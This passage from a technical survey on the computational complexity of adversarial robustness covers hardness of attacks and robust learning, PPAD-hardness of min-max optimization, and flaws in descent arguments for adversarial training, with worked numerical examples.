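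If the conjecture holds, the theorem therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every ReLU network and every restriction on its parameters. It doesn't show that CIFAR-10 classifiers are among the hard cases. Marro and Lombardi chose a worst-case analysis because it needs no assumptions about the data, and acknowledge that some cases may be much easier. They expect the gap to matter in practice because it does in logic, where formulas with "there is" followed by "for every" are much harder to solve than SAT. They also point to the many defenses that attackers have broken, though those defenses may have failed for other reasons.

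### Measured attacks on small networks

We can also infer little from worst-case NP-hardness about how hard typical networks are to attack. Marro and Lombardi tested this by comparing heuristic attacks with an exact solver, MIPVerify, which finds the smallest change to an image that alters the network's label. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways, two of which included PGD adversarial training.

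They ran seven heuristics on each image, including PGD, FGSM and plain random noise, and kept the failing input closest to the original. With thorough settings, this input's distance from the original exceeded the true minimum by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%. The thorough search found a distance within 1/255 of the true minimum for 79.8% of MNIST images and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images. In an ordinary image file, 1/255 is the smallest step between pixel values.

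An error of this size matters only when the true distance is just inside the attacker's budget. If the nearest failure is 7.9/255 away and the attack overestimates that distance by 2.21%, it finds a failure at about 8.07/255. A test with a budget of 8/255 would then wrongly count the image as robust.

The heuristics also needed far less computation. The fast settings took about eight hours on a six-core desktop with a consumer graphics card. The main experiment, with the thorough attacks and the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

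However, the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver can't handle large ones. With ordinary training, they classified just 48–56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver couldn't confirm the minimum, and the heuristics may do worse on those.

So on these networks, the NP-hardness of attacking makes little difference to an attacker. Marro and Lombardi didn't make a similar measurement for training, which would require finding the most robust parameters for each architecture. The extra hardness of training might matter just as little in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish this either way.

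### Tasks that are hard to learn robustly

Other proofs concern learning from random examples, which is closer to what trainers do. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are easy to fool. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may be computationally infeasible even with enough data, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They show that computation can be the obstacle by constructing a task where it is.

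Both classes look like random noise in $d$ dimensions. They differ only within a secret subspace, where each class's values cluster around a different set of points. Even there, both classes match ordinary Gaussian noise in their mean, variance and many higher moments. Someone who knows the subspace can tell the classes apart despite sizeable perturbations. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn a robust classifier.

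Bubeck and colleagues then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. An ordinarily trained classifier can use this coordinate alone to predict the label, but an attacker who can move inputs by more than $\rho$ can erase the difference between the classes. To be robust to this attacker, the learner has to find the secret subspace among exponentially many candidates.

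Bubeck and colleagues prove that this is infeasible for any statistical-query algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the data and never from individual examples. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the averages are extremely precise. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, and the statistical-query model covers most known learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent. It also covers adversarial training, whose updates are averages of gradients. It doesn't cover some other methods, such as classifying an input by its nearest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for these too, but they couldn't prove it.

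*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to cover every efficient algorithm. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits from a generator that does arithmetic modulo $N$, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can, under the quadratic residuosity assumption that recognizing squares modulo $N$ is infeasible without the factors of $N$. An extra bit again reveals the label until an attacker changes it.

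Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the classifier that knows the primes in this construction is efficient only against a fixed number of bit flips. To undo an attack, it has to try every combination of bits that the attacker might have flipped. For 1,000 bits, there are about 500,000 combinations with two flips and about $10^{23}$ with ten.

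They repair this with error-correcting codes, which can recover a message after some of its bits have changed, and they prove three results under different assumptions:

- If one-way functions exist, there are tasks with an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to one eighth of the bits, but no efficient algorithm can learn any useful robust classifier. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography requires them.
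- If learning parity with noise or learning with errors is hard, there are similar tasks that tolerate on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ changes to $m$ bits. Both problems involve recovering a secret from linear equations that contain random errors. In these tasks, a learner can even generate convincing new examples of each class and still be unable to classify robustly.
- If some function is hard to compute on typical inputs, there are tasks where a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does.

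Marro and Lombardi describe learning parity with noise as NP-hard. Decoding is NP-hard in the worst case, but cryptography needs random instances to be hard, and their hardness is still an assumption.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier that has many adversarial examples, but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them. As Marro and Lombardi explain, the method requires inputs to carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker can't efficiently forge.

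All these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural ones behave the same way. They prove, as a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one would yield a one-way function. They would be very surprised if sorting photographs produced new cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks may have an efficient training method that nobody has found yet. However, the converse applies only when a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. A task where different attacks defeat different learners could still be hard without producing any cryptography.

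### Which assumptions still stand

AI systems overturned one major hardness assumption in October 2026 and weakened the case for others soon afterwards. As far as is publicly known, none of the assumptions behind the results above has been overturned.

| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training is in a harder class than attacking | NP ≠ coNP | Unproved, widely believed |
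| Robust learning can be infeasible for statistical-query algorithms | None | Proved |
| Robust learning can be infeasible for all efficient algorithms | One-way functions exist, or a stronger assumption such as quadratic residuosity | Unproved, no public refutation |
| Sometimes only inefficient robust classifiers exist | Some function is hard on average | Unproved, no public refutation |

The refuted assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant $c > 0$, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$, but much faster than any fixed power of $n$.

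Marro and Lombardi did not assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Their construction uses one pixel per variable, so ETH would have implied that worst-case attacks take time exponential in the number of pixels. That estimate is no longer supported, but if P ≠ NP, there is still no efficient attack that works on every network.

The algorithm is unlikely to help attackers either. Fortnow notes that translating other NP problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the advantage disappears, and translating a large network would probably do the same. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

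According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the wave of AI proofs that OpenAI released earlier that month brought P versus NP no closer to a solution. The case for P ≠ NP has always been informal. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch cites the many failed attempts to solve SAT efficiently, but he finds it more persuasive that an efficient solution would make every problem in NP easy. Failed attempts also counted in favour of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so they are weaker evidence now than they seemed a year ago.

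Learning with errors is a lattice problem, so Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November 2026 bear on it more directly. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that they describe a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees no danger to those standards from the results, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). The theorem by Degwekar and colleagues assumes only that learning with errors is hard for ordinary computers, so a quantum attack would not undermine it. The theorem also works with learning parity with noise, which isn't a lattice problem.

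Quadratic residuosity is in more doubt. A large quantum computer could break it by factoring $N$, and there may now be other threats. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). According to Martin, the British agency confirmed a day later that the discovery was separate from the lattice work but declined to name the algorithms. It is therefore unclear whether factoring is involved.

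The construction by Bubeck and colleagues would fail if the quadratic residuosity assumption were false, but Degwekar and colleagues assume only that some one-way function exists. They also prove a converse, that if no one-way function exists, any task with an efficient robust classifier has an efficient way to learn one, at least under their strict definition.

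## Can gradient methods solve the min-max problem?

If the usual conjectures hold, no efficient method can always find robust parameters. Ordinary deep learning faces a similar obstacle, since finding the lowest possible loss is also NP-hard in general. In practice, it is enough for gradient descent to reach a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. The natural counterpart for adversarial training is a point where neither the trainer nor the attacker can gain by a small change. Such points are much harder to find than local minima, and they can be useless to the trainer.

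### Two small examples

Suppose a minimizer chooses $x$ and a maximizer chooses $y$, both from 0 to 1, and the objective is $f(x,y) = (x-y)^2$. If the minimizer moves first, it should choose ½. The maximizer will then choose 0 or 1, and the loss will be ¼. If the minimizer moves second, it can copy $y$ and get a loss of 0. So there is no pair of choices that both players would keep after seeing the other's. If the numbers differ, the minimizer would change its choice, and if they are equal, the maximizer would.

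Gradient descent-ascent moves both players at once. Each step shifts $x$ down its gradient and $y$ up its gradient, here with step size $\eta$:

$$x \leftarrow x - 2\eta(x-y), \qquad y \leftarrow y - 2\eta(x-y).$$

$x$ and $y$ move by the same amount in the same direction. From $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.4$, they fall together until $y$ stops at 0, and then $x$ falls to 0 too. Both gradients are zero at $(0,0)$, so the method settles there. But $x = 0$ is one of the minimizer's two worst choices, because a maximizer who sees it can choose $y = 1$ and cause a loss of 1.

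The second example is $f(x,y) = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any numbers. This objective is linear in each player's number, so it is convex-concave, and its solution is $(0,0)$. With a step size of 0.1, descent-ascent changes the squared distance from the solution to

$$(x-0.1y)^2 + (y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

The players spiral outward, and after 100 steps they are $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times as far from the solution as at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

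Convex-concave problems have good remedies. One is to average the positions, as in the methods described earlier. Another is the extragradient method, where both players take a trial step, then move from their original positions using the gradients computed at the trial point. On $xy$ with the same step size, this multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 0.9901 at each step, so after 100 steps the players are 0.61 times as far from the solution as when they started.

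Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, extend the extragradient method to some objectives that are not convex-concave. Write $u$ for the pair $(x,y)$ and $V(u) = (\nabla_x f, -\nabla_y f)$ for the direction that descent-ascent follows backwards. They assume that some stationary point $u^*$ satisfies

$$V(u) \cdot (u - u^*) \ge -\frac{c}{2}\,|V(u)|^2 \quad \text{for every } u,$$

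where $c$ must be small compared with the inverse of the objective's smoothness constant. This limits how strongly a step can lead away from $u^*$. For $xy$ the left side is always 0, so the condition holds with $c = 0$. Their method then finds a point where the gradient has size at most $\tau$ in on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps. The condition has to hold at every pair of choices, though, which would be very hard to check for a deep network.

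### What counts as a local solution

Without such a condition, the first question is what to look for. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, define an approximate local min-max point with error $\tau$ and radius $r$. It is an allowed pair $(x^*, y^*)$ such that

$$f(x^*, y^*) < f(x, y^*) + \tau \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ within } r \text{ of } x^*,$$

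$$f(x^*, y^*) > f(x^*, y) - \tau \quad \text{for every allowed } y \text{ within } r \text{ of } y^*.$$

So neither player can gain $\tau$ or more by moving at most $r$ while the other stays put. In the first example, $(0,0)$ meets this condition whenever $r^2 < \tau$.

The difficulty depends on the radius. Let $G$ be the steepest slope of $f$ and $K$ be its smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

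| Radius | With $\tau = 0.01$, $G = 1$, $K = 2$ | Does a solution exist? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r < \tau/G$ | below 0.01 | Every point is one | None |
| $\sqrt{\tau/K} \le r < \sqrt{2\tau/K}$ | about 0.07 to 0.1 | Always | PPAD-complete to find |
| As large as the whole domain | about 1 or more | Sometimes | NP-hard to decide whether one exists |

The last row covers global solutions. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even when the permitted error is a fixed constant. In the middle row, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a local solution exists. They use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves in place. One step of descent-ascent, followed by projection back into the allowed set, is such a map, and its fixed points are local solutions. However, Brouwer's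 theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find one.

The class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", captures searches of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-a-Line, involves a graph with $2^n$ nodes and two small programs that compute the next and previous nodes for any node. Each node has at most one next node and one previous node, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The searcher starts at one end of a line and has to find another end, which must exist because every line has two. Following the line will eventually reach it, but with $n = 300$ the line could pass through about $10^{90}$ nodes.

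PPAD contains every search problem that an efficient method can translate into End-of-a-Line. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game and finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point are both PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that these problems have no efficient method, but like P ≠ NP, this is unproved. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence than NP-hardness that a problem has no efficient method, because P = NP would make every PPAD problem easy, but nobody knows whether efficient methods for every PPAD problem would imply P = NP.

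### Why minimization is easier

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that finding a local min-max point can take a number of queries exponential in the number of variables $d$, even if $1/\tau$, $G$ and $K$ grow only polynomially with $d$. Each query returns the value and gradient of $f$ at a chosen point.

Local minimization is far cheaper. If $f$ stays between $-B$ and $B$, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in on the order of $BK/\tau$ queries, so halving the error doubles the work. Until it reaches such a minimum, every step lowers the objective by at least some fixed amount, and the objective can fall by at most $2B$ in total. (If the error is instead the size of the remaining gradient, the count grows as $1/\tau^2$, which is still polynomial.)

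Descent-ascent has no quantity that must keep falling. Suppose each player has two options, with these losses:

| | Maximizer picks 1 | Maximizer picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimizer picks A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Minimizer picks B** | 0 | 1 |

The minimizer starts at A and the maximizer at 1, where the loss is 1. The minimizer switches to B, and the loss drops to 0. The maximizer switches to 2, and the loss returns to 1. The minimizer then goes back to A, and the maximizer goes back to 1. Every switch helped the player who made it, but after four switches both are back where they started. No quantity that depends only on the two choices could fall at every switch, because it would have to end the loop below its starting value. If both players were minimizing the loss, it would fall at every switch, and they could never return to where they started.

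The same difference explains why an objective's local min-max points can be hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues compare long paths along which each move helps the player who makes it. When both players minimize, the objective keeps falling, so its value shows how far along the path a point is. When the players are opposed, the same few values can repeat along the whole path. A searcher who queries a point in the middle then learns only about its immediate surroundings, and may have to follow the path from start to end.

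### Removing the link between the players

The 2020 proof requires $x$ and $y$ to stay close together, so each player's choice restricts the other's. This limitation matters for adversarial training, where the attacker can use any perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, whatever the parameters are. Researchers call such independent limits product constraints.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows why the hardness proof needs the link between the players' constraints. The proof starts with a vector-valued function $v$ for which it is PPAD-hard to find a point where movement along $-v$ stops, either because $v$ is zero or because the boundary blocks it. Let $f(x,y) = (x-y)\cdot v(x)$. The maximizer follows its gradient, which is exactly $-v(x)$. The minimizer moves against its gradient, which is $v(x)$ plus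 a term proportional to $x-y$. The link keeps $x$ and $y$ close, so this term is negligible and both players move approximately along $-v(x)$. Finding a local min-max point therefore also finds a point where movement along $-v$ stops. Without the link, the extra term can be large and the argument fails.

*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2020 query bound still applies when $f$ is concave in $y$. With product constraints, such objectives need only a polynomial number of queries, so the link makes even these easy problems hard. For more than five years, it therefore remained possible that the link alone caused the hardness.

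Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, ruled this out in February 2026. They proved that finding a local min-max point is PPAD-hard even when every variable of both players can range freely from 0 to 1. Proofs for other games often make one player imitate the other, but in a min-max problem the other player would then want to escape. Bernasconi and Castiglioni found a way to use both outcomes:

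1. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit of logic gates that can feed back into itself. The task is to give every node the value 0, 1 or "undefined" without breaking any gate's rules.
2. Each node gets its own variables $x$ and $y$. The node counts as 1 if they are far apart and as 0 if they are close.
3. For each node, the objective contains a product $s \cdot H$. The factor $s$ is the value that the node's gate should produce from its inputs, and $H$ depends only on the node's own variables.
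4. If $s = 0$, the product disappears and the remaining terms bring $x$ and $y$ together, so the node correctly counts as 0. If $s = 1$, $H$ is supposed to drive them apart.

The last step can't always work. By Brouwer's theorem, any $H$ of the kind Bernasconi and Castiglioni need has some point where $x$ and $y$ are equal and neither player has an incentive to move. They therefore choose an $H$ for which finding this point would solve a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality. Every local min-max point then gives either a valid assignment for the circuit or a solution to the second problem.

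A node also feeds into later gates, so moving its variables changes those gates' terms, which adds an unwanted force of unknown strength to the node's gradient. To cancel this force, the construction uses $n$ copies of the node's variables, each with a different counterforce from an evenly spaced range. The range widens in proportion to $n$, but the unwanted force grows only like $\log n$, so with enough copies, the counterforce must nearly cancel it in some of them.

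### How far the hardness extends

This proof left open whether a method could solve the problem with few queries if it had unlimited computing time between them. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that it couldn't. Their exponential lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and it also holds for methods that use second or higher derivatives, up to any fixed order.

However, the bound is weak for problems of practical size. The proof turns a circuit with $m$ nodes into a problem with $d$ variables, where $d$ is on the order of $m^{12}$, and shows that the number of queries grows at least as fast as $2^{cm^{1/3}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. The exponent is therefore proportional to $d^{1/36}$, which is only about 1.8 for a billion variables. The number of queries actually needed may be much higher. The proof also requires the permitted error to shrink as $d$ grows, and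 it is unknown whether a fixed error can be reached in polynomially many queries.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even if $f$ is as simple as a quadratic polynomial in which each variable appears in at most three terms. The hard cases are sums of products of two variables, like $xy$, but some of the products are of two variables that belong to the same player.

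The problem is not trivial even with very few variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each player controls a single number, any deterministic method needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ queries to find an approximate resting point of descent-ascent. For $\tau = 10^{-6}$, that is about 1,000 queries, up to a constant factor. Minimizing over a single number takes only about 20, because a searcher can use the sign of the slope to halve the interval at each step. Even if the searcher has a program for $f$, the two-number problem is hard for CLS, a class that lies inside PPAD and contains the search for points where gradient descent stops.

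### What the trainer needs instead

All these theorems concern points where neither player can improve by making a small change, but adversarial training doesn't need such a point. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) emphasizes that adversarial training is a sequential game, so the trainer should minimize the worst-case loss $W(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$.

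If $f$ is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, some $x$ minimizes $W(x)$, even when no balanced pair exists. In the first example, $W(x)$ is the larger of $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$, and its minimum is ¼, at $x = ½$.

Checking whether either player can improve with a small step is a poor way to find this minimum. Descent-ascent can stop at $x = 0$, where $W$ is 1. If it starts at the best choice, $x = ½$, with the attacker at $y = 0$, the gradient in $x$ is 1, so the next step moves $x$ away.

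Now give the trainer a perfect solver for the inner problem. At each step, the solver finds the worst $y$ for the current $x$, and the trainer takes a gradient step with $y$ held fixed. With a step size of 0.1, this gives:

| Step | $x$ | Worst $y$ | $W(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 1 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 1 | 0.312 |

The trainer quickly moves $x$ close to ½ but then keeps overshooting. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, $x$ gets as close to ½ as desired.

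Jin and colleagues note that efficient guarantees are available whenever the trainer can solve the inner problem approximately. This is because $W$ is weakly convex. Suppose that for every $y$, $f$ is smooth in $x$ with constant $K$. Then $f(x,y) + \frac{K}{2}|x|^2$ is convex in $x$. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so $W(x) + \frac{K}{2}|x|^2$ is convex too. This argument doesn't restrict how $f$ varies with $y$, so $f$ may have any number of peaks in $y$.

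Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) prove in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$ on weakly convex functions* that ordinary gradient steps on a weakly convex function reach a nearly stationary point in on the order of $1/\tau^4$ steps, even if the gradients come from random samples of the data. If the bound on the gradients, the diameter of the trainer's set, and $K$ are all 1, then 160,000 steps are enough for $\tau = 0.1$. Halving $\tau$ takes 16 times as many steps. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound on the number of steps, although it may affect those three constants.

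"Nearly stationary" needs care because $W$ can have kinks. At $x = 0.49$, its slope is −1.02, even though the minimum is only 0.01 away. Davis and Drusvyatskiy therefore measure progress with a smoothed version of $W$, called the Moreau envelope:

$$M_\lambda(x) = \min_z \left\{ W(z) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}|z-x|^2 \right\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $z$ for $x = 0.49$ is 0.5, and the envelope's slope is $(0.49-0.5)/0.1 = -0.1$. In general, a small slope means $x$ is close to a point where $W$ is almost stationary. The envelope can also serve as the measure of progress that descent-ascent lacks, because such steps approximately descend on it, according to *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018).

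This result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because it assumes a perfect solver for the inner maximization. For ReLU networks, that maximization is NP-hard in general, although heuristic attacks get close to the true maximum on small networks. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption, and their worst-case loss may not be weakly convex.

If the attack stops at a lower peak, the trainer's next step can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose $x = 0.3$ and the attack starts at $y = 0.2$. Gradient ascent moves $y$ away from $x$ and stops at $y = 0$, where the loss is 0.09. It misses $y = 1$, where the loss is 0.49. The trainer's next step lowers $x$ to 0.24. The loss under the attack falls from 0.09 to about 0.06, while the worst-case loss rises from 0.49 to about 0.58.

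Even with a perfect solver, a stationary point of the worst-case loss may still have a high loss. One example is a two-layer network for ten classes, with no bias terms and a smooth activation function that outputs 0 for an input of 0. If every weight is zero, the network gives each class a probability of 10% whatever the attacker does. The gradient is zero for every perturbation, so the point is stationary, with a worst-case loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Training normally avoids this point because it starts from random weights. But the convergence theorem doesn't limit how high the worst-case loss can be where training ends. Jin and colleagues also note that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general.

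## Does each step of adversarial training reduce the worst-case loss?

A step of adversarial training does not always reduce the worst-case loss. A small enough step lowers the loss on the input that the attack found, but it may raise the loss on other allowed inputs. If it raises the loss on an input that was equally bad, the worst-case loss rises too. This can happen even with a perfect attack, although Mądry and colleagues stated a result that would rule it out.

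### Danskin's theorem

The trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss $W(\theta)$, but the training loop computes the gradient of $L$ with $\delta$ held constant. The worst $\delta$ usually changes when $\theta$ does, so it isn't obvious that the trainer can ignore that change.

Suppose $\theta$ and $\delta$ are single numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$. The worst $\delta$ is $\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $W(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, which has slope $\theta$. If $\delta$ is held constant at that value, the slope of the loss in $\theta$ is $\delta$, which is also $\theta$. The two slopes agree because the loss is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so a small adjustment by the attacker barely changes the loss.

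Danskin's theorem, from 1966, covers the general case. Let $\mathcal{S}^*$ be the set of *all* perturbations that reach the maximum. If $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, and the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous in both $\theta$ and $\delta$, then the slope of $W$ in a direction $d$ is

$$W'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*} \; d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

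This slope is the one-sided rate at which $W$ changes as $\theta$ starts to move along $d$. If there is only one worst perturbation, $W$ has an ordinary gradient, which the trainer computes. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that there is only one for a linear classifier when the attacker can move the input a fixed distance in any direction. The worst perturbation then points directly along or against the weights, depending on the label.

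Papers often give only this simple version. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, describes the theorem as equating the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum. It warns that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but doesn't mention ties.

### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem correctly in their appendix. They then take the gradient $h$ at any one worst perturbation and derive the corollary that if $h$ isn't zero, a small step along $-h$ lowers $W$.

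Their proof applies the theorem to the direction $+h$. The maximum over all worst perturbations is at least the value for the chosen one, so

$$W'(\theta; h) \ge h \cdot h > 0.$$

This proves that a step along $+h$ *raises* the worst-case loss. For a smooth function, the opposite step would lower it, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink, where both steps raise it. *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course by Cevher (2023), gives the simplest example, $\max_{\delta \in [-1,1]} x\delta = |x|$. At $x = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and the trainer moves $x$ to a negative number, where the worst-case loss is higher.

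The trainer has nothing to gain in that example, because $x = 0$ is already the minimum. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. The same can happen when a better step is available. Suppose two inputs are tied for worst, each with a loss of 1, and the gradients of their losses are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0.5)$. If the losses are linear in the two parameters, steps of length 0.1 have these effects:

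| Step against | Loss on input 1 | Loss on input 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1 = (1, 0)$ | 0.900 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| $g_2 = (-1, 0.5)$ | 1.089 | 0.888 | 1.089 |
| Their average, $(0, 0.25)$ | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| $(0.059, 0.235)$ | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |

Training only on the input the attack returns raises the worst-case loss, whichever input that is. A smaller step reduces the rise but doesn't remove it. Even averaging the two gradients leaves the worst-case loss unchanged.

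The vector in the last row is the shortest one that ends on the line segment between $g_1$ and $g_2$. To find it, write the points on the segment as $a g_1 + (1-a) g_2$. The squared length is

$$(2a-1)^2 + 0.25(1-a)^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 9/17$, giving $v = (1/17, 4/17)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 1/17, so a step against $v$ lowers both losses equally. The same method works for any number of tied inputs. If $v$ is the shortest weighted average of their gradients, then $v \cdot g \ge |v|^2$ for every gradient $g$, since otherwise moving $v$ slightly towards $g$ would shorten it. If $v$ is zero, no direction has a negative slope.

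Exact ties would be rare if parameters were random, but training tends to produce them because it lowers the highest loss until another one is just as high. Near-ties also limit the step size. If the loss on input 2 started at 0.99 instead of 1, a step against $g_1$ would reduce the worst-case loss only if it were shorter than 0.01.

Measurements suggest that near-ties are common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box. Cevher also reports, in the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, that different starting points lead to clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

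### Using several attacks for one step

Latorre and colleagues base their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the shortest vector. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The trainer runs PGD from several starting points, computes a parameter gradient for each result, and finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients. The trainer then rescales this average to length 1 and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DDi takes several times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and the step may still raise the loss on a tied input that none of the attacks found.

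On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than ordinary PGD training and improved robustness faster early in training. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network using statistics from the current batch. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and the researchers acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

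Raina and colleagues found a further problem when they used DDi to train text classifiers. On film reviews, the DDi model classified 61% of texts correctly under an attack that replaces words, compared with 20% for an ordinarily trained model. But the DDi model gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.97%, so changing a word barely affected the probabilities that the attack used to guide its search. They divided the model's scores by a constant, which made the probabilities less extreme without changing any label. They then repeated the attack and tested the altered texts on the original DDi model. Its accuracy fell to 23%, below the 27% of a model trained with ordinary PGD.

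They traced the overconfidence to DDi's rescaling of every gradient to length 1. Adding this rescaling to ordinary PGD training produced the same illusion, and removing it from DDi brought the average probability down to 97%. So on these texts, almost all of DDi's apparent advantage came from an implementation detail rather than better descent directions. They didn't test image classifiers, where the advantage might be real.

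### A high loss without an error

An attack can also mislead the trainer by perfectly maximizing the wrong quantity. The attacker and the trainer both care about classification error, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Error is useless for gradient methods because it is flat almost everywhere, so both use a surrogate loss instead. This is usually cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

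Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is reasonable for the trainer but not for the attacker. An error requires some wrong class to be at least as probable as the correct one, so $p$ can be at most ½ and cross-entropy must be at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A trainer who gets it below that has prevented the error. But an attacker who raises it above 0.69 hasn't necessarily caused one. With ten classes, the attacker might have to choose between these two inputs:

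| Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.099 (nine classes tied) | 2.21 | No |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will choose the harmless input. Only a cross-entropy above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees an error, because $p$ is then below 0.1 and some other class must have more than 0.1. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the prediction may be right or wrong.

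The reason is easier to see in terms of the scores $z_j$ that the network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Let $m_j = z_j - z_y$ be the margin of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$. It is positive when the wrong class wins, so its sign is the opposite of the linear classifier's margin. Cross-entropy is then

$$L = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{m_j}\right).$$

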